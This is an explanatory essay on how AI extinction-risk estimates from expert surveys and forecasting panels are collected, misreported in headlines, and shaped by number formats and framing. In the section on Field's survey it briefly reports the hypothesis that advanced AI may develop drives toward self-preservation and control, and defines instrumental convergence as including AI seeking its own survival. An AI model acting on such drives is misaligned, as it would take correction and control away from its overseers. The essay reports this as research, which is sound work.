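Even basic facts about the tournament have changed in the retelling. The Forecasting Research Institute described its 169 participants as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in one post, and reversed the numbers in another.

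Organizers can also select respondents for their opinions. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" participants, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. This was a reasonable way to study a disagreement, but it would be a poor basis for an average, because the midpoint of the two figures, about 10%, is close to neither group's view.

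In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111, about two-thirds of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off AIs that misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

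The less concerned respondents were less familiar with AI safety concepts. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI risk should start by explaining such concepts. The survey doesn't show that explanations would raise concern, though, because people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it.

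The mix of respondents affected the totals, and a survey that recruited more safety researchers would have found more concern. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated (1 for strong disagreement, 5 for strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry averaged 3.57. The safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship program.

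Field's results could also support two opposite headlines. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent because a person can think a danger deserves attention and also think others exaggerate it. A headline that used only one percentage would put these people on one side of the debate.

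### The people who didn't answer

AI Impacts invited everyone who had recently published in six leading venues and whose email address it could find, which avoids much of the problem of choosing experts. But only 15% of those it reached took part in 2023. About half of the respondents, or roughly 7.5% of the people contacted, gave a 5% or higher chance of extinction or disempowerment. Without further evidence about the 85% who didn't take part, the share of everyone contacted who would give such an estimate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

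Surveys of this kind often have low response rates. Grace and her colleagues cite a review of 199 surveys that had a median response rate of 26%. The review also found that one can expect a rate of about 10% when a survey is sent to more than 20,000 people. A low rate biases the results if people who answered had different opinions from those who didn't. If worried researchers were much more likely to reply, for example, the median risk estimate would be too high.

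Several facts make a large bias of this kind unlikely. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered everyone $50, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5%, which also counts against a large bias.

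Some people do refuse to take the survey because of their views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the perspective of "AI doomers" and objected that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. The question about good and bad long-run outcomes does make that assumption, but the three that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment do not.

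A very small informal poll suggested that such refusals might account for 10% of non-respondents, a share Grace considers unlikely. The median for everyone would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile if that share is correct, if all of these people would have answered below 5%, and if the other non-respondents think like the respondents. According to Grace, the answer at that percentile is also 5%, so the median would not change.

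Known demographic differences are small or point in opposite directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who responded gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would have raised the result.

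Other critics question whom AI Impacts invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the six venues still excluded the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers, and suspected that the respondents would be more junior as a result. Her first point means that the result describes only the kinds of researchers who publish in the six venues. The evidence on non-response makes it likely that 5% fairly summarizes those researchers' answers, but it doesn't show that they are good forecasters.

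### The outcome and the condition

A reader also needs to know what event a probability refers to and the assumptions behind it. Both are easy to lose when the number comes from a survey with many questions, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 to collect regular forecasts about AI from more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

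Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel answered questions about major harm from AI. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It requested separate forecasts for two futures. If progress is slow, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. If progress is rapid, AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

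| Event | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, over 10% of people die | Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe, over 10% of people die | Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, over 10% of people die | Rapid AI progress | – | – | 15% |
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | None | – | 62% | – |

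None of these figures is an estimate of extinction. The threshold in the catastrophe questions is about 800 million deaths. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100 was 2.13%, more than five times their 0.38% for extinction. A reader who accepts the panel's 10% would still have to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is to kill everyone to get a probability of extinction.

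The 62% estimate is for the outcome furthest from extinction. An event could qualify by killing 50 people, or by doing $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. The forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks or of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Readers who had just seen warnings of extinction would probably misunderstand a headline such as "Experts see 62% chance of AI disaster", even though it would be defensible.

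Experts also gave a 50% chance that the smaller event happens by 2035, assuming it happens by 2050. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore about half of 62%, or 31%. (This is approximate, because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products.) Quoting the 50% without its condition overstates the forecast by more than half.

Dropping the condition from the catastrophe forecasts changes the number even more. The forecasts were 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly, so a headline that says experts put the risk at 10%, or at 2%, would leave out the assumed pace. An overall probability has to weight each forecast by the chance of that pace. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would arrive at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

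The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk roughly fivefold. That is correct for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. Someone retelling the result could easily repeat the fivefold figure without saying which dates it applies to.

### A forecast about forecasters

To combine the two catastrophe forecasts, a reader needs the probability of rapid progress. The institute had not asked for that probability, but the panel's first report, in 2025, seemed to provide it by stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030.

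The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was the average forecast of the share who would choose rapid progress. It wasn't the probability of rapid progress, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

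Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) raised the problem with the example of a volcano. Suppose researchers ask what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree with one another, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. A person who gives an eruption a 30% chance could answer 0%, the most likely result, or 30%, the average of the possible results.

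The institute's scoring method favors the average share. If all the panel's members will judge correctly whether rapid progress has happened, that average equals the probability of rapid progress, and the institute's original wording would have done little harm. The pseudonymous writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) why the two may not be equal when the panel can be wrong.

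Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. They should then expect an average of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose it. Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicts a 23% share gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The gap between the published 23% and the experts' real beliefs depends on how reliable they expected one another to be, and the survey had no question about that.

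A footnote in the report also confused matters by describing the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. That differs from both the probability of the scenario and the share of panelists choosing it. titotal argues that if the survey's own team mixed up the three, many respondents probably did too. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it.

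The institute asked such an indirect question because anyone can score the answers by counting the panel's votes. Nobody could score a direct forecast, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid. Ezra Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence. His argument is fair to the report, but less fair to readers who saw only the 23% figure, which the institute had featured in its public announcement.

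By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show whether respondents understood the question that way. titotal suggests that future surveys ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then separately ask for predictions of the panel's votes that researchers can score.

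### What happened to three well-known claims

Errors are harder to correct once other people repeat them. In 2023, people spread the mistaken claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who repeated it.

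The claim came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of authors at two machine-learning conferences. Of its 738 respondents, 162 answered the question about human inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* recounts how the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the "half of AI researchers" to half of those 162, or 81 people. The popular version left out the general question, whose median was 5%. It also left out the question's reference to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some of the 81 may have been thinking of a future in which people survive.

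The small sample was less of a problem than critics suggested. A random sample of 162 can estimate a share near one-half to within about eight percentage points, and the share was almost the same, 51%, when AI Impacts repeated the question with a larger group in 2023. On a broader question about long-run outcomes, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to the "extremely bad" category fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. An accurate version of the claim would have been that about half of the researchers who answered one question gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power.

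Small differences in wording can also change the claim. The preprint of the 2023 survey states in one place that up to 51.4% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance", and elsewhere that they gave 10% or more. Only the second can be right, because the median for that question was exactly 10%, which means at most half of the answers were higher.

The second distortion is reporting a probability as a share of people. A median of 5% means that about half of the researchers gave a chance of 5% or more, and 47% of those who answered the general question in 2023 gave at least 10%. "5% of experts believe AI will cause human extinction" instead describes a small minority with a firm belief, and a reader would conclude that the other 95% see no danger.

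At least one researcher seems to have made this mistake too. Field's introduction reports that when AI Impacts asked when AI will exceed human performance, "10% answered 2026". The survey's reports give the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 10% chance, not the share of respondents who chose a given year.

Coverage of the 2023 survey understated its results in another way. Among researchers who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of these optimists gave such outcomes a "non-zero" chance, which would include anyone who answered 0.1%. Scientific American kept the threshold, writing that half of respondents had predicted a probability of 5% or more. This wording was only a few words longer than the headlines it was criticizing, which said that researchers think there is a 5%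 chance.

The third distortion changed a deadline. Hubinger's estimate was for "the next decade", to about 2036. Coxon's warning, which included no probability, was for "the end of the decade", around 2030. Fortune (2026) reported the two deadlines separately. Axios combined them, writing in its opening sentence that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the next decade" in the article but "within the decade" in the subheading, which could mean either date.

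Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but, a few lines later, restated the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". This combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline into a forecast that neither of them made. It is also a stronger claim than Hubinger's, since someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% may think nearly all of the danger comes after 2030. Shendruk was arguing that readers should distrust such numbers, so the mistake probably wasn't meant to alarm them.

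## Does the same risk seem larger as a percentage, a frequency or "1 in X"?

A journalist who correctly reports an estimate's event, deadline and source still has to choose how to write the number. A 10% chance, 10 chances in 100 and 1 chance in 10 are equal, but in experiments on dangers other than AI, people, including some professional risk assessors, often find one more alarming than another.

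In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a psychiatric hospital. Some read that patients like him had an estimated 20% chance of committing an act of violence, while others read that an estimated 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit one. In the first group, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% in the second.

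Slovic and his colleagues attribute the difference to mental images. The percentage made people think of one man who would probably hurt nobody, while the count of twenty made them think of violent patients.

This explanation makes it hard to transfer the result to AI, because a hospital can find 100 patients like Mr. Jones but there is only one humanity. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of medical decision aids, recommends "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over a bare "10% chance" of diabetes, which does not specify the group. A writer can't specify such a group for an extinction estimate. If a writer gives only "10 out of 100", some readers may supply their own group and conclude that a tenth of the world's people will die, which would be a global catastrophe but not extinction.

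People make such mistakes even with familiar forecasts. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many wrongly thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Writing "10 chances in 100" avoids the misreading about deaths, but it removes the group of people that made the count so vivid for the clinicians.

Other comparisons of percentages and counts had similar but less dramatic results. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* found that counts made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four imaginary cases. In *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision*, Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026) gave people in Japan recent infection statistics in April 2023, when most respondents were overestimating their risk. Percentages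 lowered perceived risk, but counts did not. This comparison was looser than one between "20%" and "20 out of 100", because a count of infections may sound large to people who don't consider the size of the population.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

The choice of denominator can also change how large a risk seems. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) asked people to rate the riskiness of well-known causes of death, with death rates given per 100 people in one session and per 10,000 in another. Participants rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the first rate (12.86%) is little more than half the second, according to Bonner and Newell's *How to make a risk seem riskier* (2008). People seemed to respond to the number of deaths and neglect the number of people it was out of, a tendency psychologists call denominator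 neglect or ratio bias.

Yamagishi's design probably made the denominator easy to overlook. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) point out in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* that Yamagishi mentioned it only at the start of each session, and that the sessions were a week apart. By the tenth cause of death, a participant might well have stopped thinking about whether the numbers were per 100 or per 10,000.

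Pighin and her colleagues found that a risk of 1 in 200 seemed larger than the same risk written as 5 in 1,000, the opposite of what would happen if people generally neglected denominators. They asked 63 patients in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya, with the malaria risk given in one of the two formats. On a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", women who read "1 in 200" rated the probability 3.8 on average, and women who read "5 in 1,000" rated it 3.1. Average worry was 5.2 and 4.2 respectively. The two groups rated the severity of malaria almost identically, so the format affected perceived likelihood and worry without making the disease seem worse.

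Further experiments suggested that a risk seems larger when the numerator is 1. On an 11-point scale, people rated a 1 in 12 chance that a child would have Down syndrome at 7.5, but rated the same chance at 6.2 when it was written as 10 in 120. When neither numerator was 1, as with 3 in 48 and 10 in 160, the ratings hardly differed. Asking people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar did not remove the effect, but it disappeared when they saw a picture with one icon per person and the affected people in a different color. Without the picture, people rated 1 in 10 at 7.4 and 10 in 100 at 5.6, and with it they rated the two at 5.9 and 6.0.

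These results seem to conflict with Yamagishi's, but the tasks differed. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, note that ratio bias typically appears when people compare two ratios shown together, while the 1-in-X effect appears when they judge a single ratio. Reading one AI risk estimate in a news story is closer to judging a single ratio.

One proposed explanation for the effect of "1 in X" is that readers sympathize with the one person affected. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, tested this in ten experiments with plans registered in advance and found little support for it. Participants found it easier to visualize "1 in 50" than "20 in 1,000", and easier to think of situations where the ratio applied. But the format made no difference to how long they took to produce an example, so the evidence that ease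 of imagining explains the effect is only suggestive. It is also unclear what a reader would imagine as the "1" in a risk of extinction.

### How large is the 1-in-X effect?

The first experiments overstated how much larger a risk seems when it is written as "1 in X". *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five replications, three of which found no statistically significant difference. Combining them with the original experiments gave 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, with an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who read "1 in X" would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

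The effect depends heavily on how people answer. In the 2018 experiments, Sirota and his colleagues gave 975 people disease risks in formats such as 1 in 13 or 7 in 91. Perceived risk differed between the two formats by 0.63 standard deviations when participants answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but by only 0.19 when they answered with numbers. A poll that asks Americans for the percentage chance of an AI disaster might therefore understate how much its wording affects how alarming the danger seems.

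Because participants gave numerical answers, the researchers could also compare their estimates with the stated probability. Both formats led participants to overestimate it, by an average of 6.0 percentage points for "1 in X" and 3.5 points for the other ratio. People who were better with numbers made smaller errors overall, but the format influenced them just as much.

Expertise may not help either. Pighin and her colleagues repeated the malaria question with 56 doctors, who gave both versions an average of 4.5. This doesn't show that medical training removes the effect, because with so few doctors the margin of error was 0.7 points in either direction, as large as the difference among the maternity patients.

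Effects on decisions are smaller than effects on ratings, but they have appeared repeatedly. Sirota and Juanchich (2019), in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, asked 1,912 British adults to imagine deciding whether to cancel a trip because of malaria or refuse a steroid because of its side effects. The steroid risk came from real materials. The website of Britain's National Health Service gave the chance of depression or hallucinations as 1 in 20, while the drug's leaflet gave it as 5 in 100. The 1-in-X format raised the odds of a cautious choice by about a third. With an effect of that size, if 30% of people would refuse the drug after reading "5 in 100", about 36% would refuse it after reading "1 in 20".

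These decisions were hypothetical. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) used real money with 1,039 participants in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*. Each participant started with £1 and could either pay 5 pence or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. In one version, 46% chose the lottery when told that 5 in 100 tickets lost, compared with 29% when told that 1 in 20 lost. The difference remained when avoiding the lottery cost 6 pence but disappeared at 7 pence, when the lottery was clearly the better deal. Format seems to matter most when the options are close in value.

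A risk tends to seem smaller as a percentage than as a frequency or "1 in X". In earlier experiments reviewed by Sirota and Juanchich, "1 in X" consistently made an event seem more likely than the equivalent percentage did. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) report British studies in which a count out of 10,000 made the risk of dying from the disease seem higher than a percentage did. They recommend using mainly percentages and adding the count for balance. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* also found a "1 in X" effect on a politically divisive subject.

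The 1-in-X format might make high estimates of P(doom) sound less alarming, for example when 50% is written as "1 in 2". *From numerical to empathy*, a study of communication between doctors and patients, found that people overestimated small probabilities in this format by about 13 percentage points and underestimated large ones by about 14.

The broadest review of this research, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), covers 466 findings from 161 articles, all about health. It rates the evidence that the 1-in-X format changes perceptions as moderate to strong. Only three techniques had evidence that strong for effects on behavior or intentions: the 1-in-X format, anecdotes, and framing outcomes as gains or losses.

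### Ten die or ninety live

The classic experiment on framing by gains and losses used the same percentages as the AI debate. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked patients, doctors and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of living five years but carried a 10% risk of dying during treatment, which radiation did not. Some participants read how many of 100 patients would live through treatment and how many would be alive later, while others read how many would die. Of those given survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those given death figures. Doctors were no less susceptible to the framing than patients or students.

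Mentioning deaths doesn't always make people more cautious, so "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" may not prompt more caution than "a 90% chance that it doesn't". Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people (72%) chose the first. When its result was worded as "400 people will die", only 22% chose it, and the rest chose the gamble. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with thousands of participants in many laboratories and found the same effect at roughly half its original size.

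In the cancer study, only one option carried an immediate danger, so emphasizing deaths made that option less attractive. In the disease problem, people could die under either program, and emphasizing deaths made a sure loss harder to accept. Which case AI resembles depends on how people see the alternatives. Someone who thinks a pause in development would be safe is choosing between a dangerous option and a safe one. Someone who thinks a pause would lead to deaths, for example by delaying medical research, may see losses on both sides, and emphasizing death might make them more willing to gamble on AI.

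The risk of extinction from AI is also hard to restate purely in terms of survival without changing the claim. A surgeon can say that 90 of 100 patients live, but the exact equivalent for a 10% risk from AI is "a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone", which still mentions killing everyone. "A 90% chance that humanity survives" sounds more reassuring but is a stronger claim. Even then, 90% may not reassure anybody, since most people have been assuming that humanity's chance of surviving the next decade is close to 100%.

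Campaigners can create a much larger effect by changing the information along with the frame. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* describes an experiment in which general practitioners considered a drug as if they were the patient. When asked about reducing their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50%, 68% said they would take the drug, compared with 18% when asked about raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second question swaps risk for survival, but it also shows that the initial risk was only 2%. A 50% reduction could also mean a drop from 40% to 20%.

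The same choice will arise with proposals to regulate AI. If a law would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, supporters could say that it halves the risk, and opponents could say that it raises the chance of avoiding extinction by one percentage point. Readers who are given both risk levels can work out either description.

### When a tenfold difference barely registers

People also often react the same way when the risk itself changes. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman (2001) told people about a chemical plant whose yearly risk of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw one figure, and the three groups judged the plant about equally risky, even though the highest risk was a hundred times the lowest. People distinguished among such small risks only when the researchers gave them detailed comparisons with other dangers.

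Most published AI estimates are far larger than that, so a study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) may be more relevant. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median offer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. Another group's offers to avoid a chance of losing $20 rose from $1 to $18. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome stirs their emotions. Even a small chance of a shock causes dread, and raising the chance adds relatively little.

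The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that frightened people concentrate on the bad outcome and demand protection almost regardless of how likely it is. He called this "probability neglect" and argued that it distorts public policy. If he is right, a news story about human extinction might cause nearly the same fear whether it gave the chance as 1%, 10% or 50%. Arguing about the number, which is the main way critics try to change minds, would then have little effect on the people who were most afraid.

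There is good reason to doubt the strong version of this claim. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) argued that the shock study didn't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of using money. People can multiply $20 by 1% to get 20 cents, but they can't do a similar calculation for a shock. McGraw and his colleagues found that people were less sensitive to probability for nonmonetary outcomes than for money, even when those outcomes aroused little emotion.

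Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments has failed to replicate. Most of their students preferred $50 to a kiss from a favorite movie star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. The Many Labs 2 project (2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments around the world, found no such reversal among about 7,000 people. The project did not repeat the shock experiment, whose unpleasant outcome makes it a closer analogy to extinction, but the failure weakens the case for the general theory behind both experiments.

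People can also neglect a small probability by treating it as zero, as many homeowners do when they buy no flood insurance. *Determinants of probability neglect and risk attitudes* links such decisions to a "threshold of concern", a probability below which people don't bother to protect themselves, and examines how emotions affect that threshold. A reader who treated AI risk this way would go from indifferent to alarmed when the estimate crossed their threshold, but would react little to changes above or below it.

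A flat response can also be reasonable. If an engineer put the chance that an apartment building would collapse overnight at 1%, nearly all the residents would leave, and they would do the same at 10%. A poll would find almost the same support for evacuation at both probabilities, even though the residents understood the numbers. Support for an AI treaty could be flat for the same reason. To show that people are neglecting probability, a researcher would need to ask about something that should vary with it, such as how much they would sacrifice to reduce the risk.

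### One trip, one year, one lifetime

The period over which a writer states a risk can make a large danger look negligible. In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, and Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suspected that they were thinking about one trip at a time. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985), the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 4 million. But people make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, and about 1 American in 140 died in a car accident. (Multiplying the first two figures gives 1 in 80, so they must be rough.)

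Slovic and his colleagues told some people the risk of driving per trip and others the risk over a lifetime. Of those given the per-trip risk, 10% said they expected to use seat belts more, compared with 39% of those given the lifetime risk. Support for compulsory protection was also higher in the lifetime group, at 78% compared with 54%. But intentions are easier to change than habits. Slovic later helped to produce television messages about lifetime risk, and by 1985 he was arguing in the *Wall Street Journal* that only new laws would get people to wear seat belts.

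Research on flooding has found a similar effect with money at stake. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments in which people bought more insurance when they saw the risk over many years. The effect persisted when participants made the decision repeatedly and saw the results. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the research, presenting a 1% yearly risk as a 10% risk over ten years could help, but presenting 0.1% a year as 1% a decade might not be enough to get people's attention.

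Insurers and engineers also describe a flood with a 1% yearly chance as a "100-year flood". *The Effects of "Time" and "Probability" Formats on Risk Perception and Decision-Making* (2026) found that, compared with a yearly probability, this format made extremely unlikely events seem less risky and somewhat likelier ones seem riskier. The format is a poor choice for extinction because it suggests an event that recurs.

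Converting between periods requires a formula. Suppose the probability of extinction within T years is p, and the yearly risk r never changes. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − r, and through all T years with probability (1 − r)^T, which must equal 1 − p. Solving for r gives

annual risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

A 10% risk over ten years is an annual risk of 1.05%, because the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895. Dividing 10% by ten would give 1%, which is slightly too low because the risk in later years applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. A 5% risk over a century is about 0.051% a year, or 1 in 1,950.

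The arithmetic is correct, but a constant yearly risk is a poor model of AI risk because the systems become more capable every year. Suppose the risk is 0.2% in the first year and grows by 0.2 percentage points annually until it reaches 2% in the tenth. The total over the decade is about 10.5%, almost the same as before, but the risk in the first year is only a fifth of the constant 1%. A politician who heard "about 1% a year" would think the risk was the same this year as in 2036.

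The yearly risk may also fall. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is safe and a 50% chance that it carries a 2.1% risk every year. They would estimate the first year's risk at 1.05%. If humanity survived for 50 years, they would have reason to think that AI was probably safe, and their yearly estimate would fall to about 0.54%.

Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also imply a risk that changes over time. Assuming slow AI progress, the experts' median forecasts for a global catastrophe correspond to roughly 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year over the next two decades and 0.02% a year after that. A group's medians may not match any one person's view, but these give little sign that the experts expect the same risk every year.

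Extending a short forecast can be even more misleading than dividing up a long one. If a 10% risk per decade continued unchanged from 2026 to 2100, the total would be about 54%. But someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 may give a lower figure for 2100, because they expect the most dangerous period to be over by 2036.

### One AI estimate in five forms

The table below applies these findings to a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Its predictions are extrapolations, because the experiments were about disease, violence, money, accidents and floods, not AI.

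| Wording | Likely reaction | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance | Less alarm than the two ratios below | The percentages in the experiments described more familiar dangers |
| 10 chances in 100 | About the same alarm as 10%, or somewhat more | Counts seem to work through images of people, and there is no group of 100 here |
| 1 chance in 10 | The most alarm of the five, especially on verbal scales | Readers may have trouble imagining any example of the "1" |
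| A 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone | Less alarm than the same risk as a chance of death | The sentence still mentions killing everyone, and 90% may sound low |
| About 1.05% a year for ten years | Probably the least alarm | The wording is equivalent only if the risk is the same every year |

The prediction for "1 in 10" has the closest numerical match, since Pighin and her colleagues tested that ratio against "10 in 100". But their participants judged a doctor's statement about a pregnancy, which few would have had reason to dispute. Readers of an AI estimate also have to decide whether to believe its source, and someone who dismisses Hubinger's number is unlikely to care whether it appears as 10% or 1 in 10.

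The yearly wording could make the biggest difference for estimates that cover a long period. AI researchers' median estimate of 5% over the next 100 years becomes 1 in 1,950 a year, which a reader could easily ignore, as people do with many small dangers. The "1 in X" format would tend to make the risk seem larger, but that effect is modest compared with an almost hundredfold drop in the number.

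## What do people understand by "unlikely", "low risk" or "could"?

Many statements about AI risk contain no number. When a company rates a danger "very low" or a researcher writes that AI "could" kill everyone, readers have to guess what probability they mean. Psychologists call such expressions verbal probabilities. The best-known example of how badly they can mislead readers comes from American intelligence.

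In March 1951, an official US estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). The answer jolted the official, whose staff had read the phrase as much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed about its main conclusion.

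Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave five phrases numerical meanings, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Some colleagues laughed at it, and Kent gave up on making it standard. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark describes a survey in which people in intelligence agreed fairly well on the meaning of "probable" but on little else.

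### The same estimate on three official scales

Official scales are now common. US intelligence agencies have one, in a directive called ICD 203, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. But the scales assign different words to the same probability:

| Probability | Kent's chart | US intelligence (ICD 203) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
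| 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 10% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | On the border between very unlikely and unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% could follow Kent's chart and write that AI will "almost certainly not" kill everyone. Few people who believe the 10% figure would choose those words, because such scales don't account for how bad the outcome is.

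The scales also have few words for small probabilities. The IPCC's lowest label, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would apply to both the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction through AI (0.38%) and the college graduates' estimate (1 in 30 million), although the first is 114,000 times as large.

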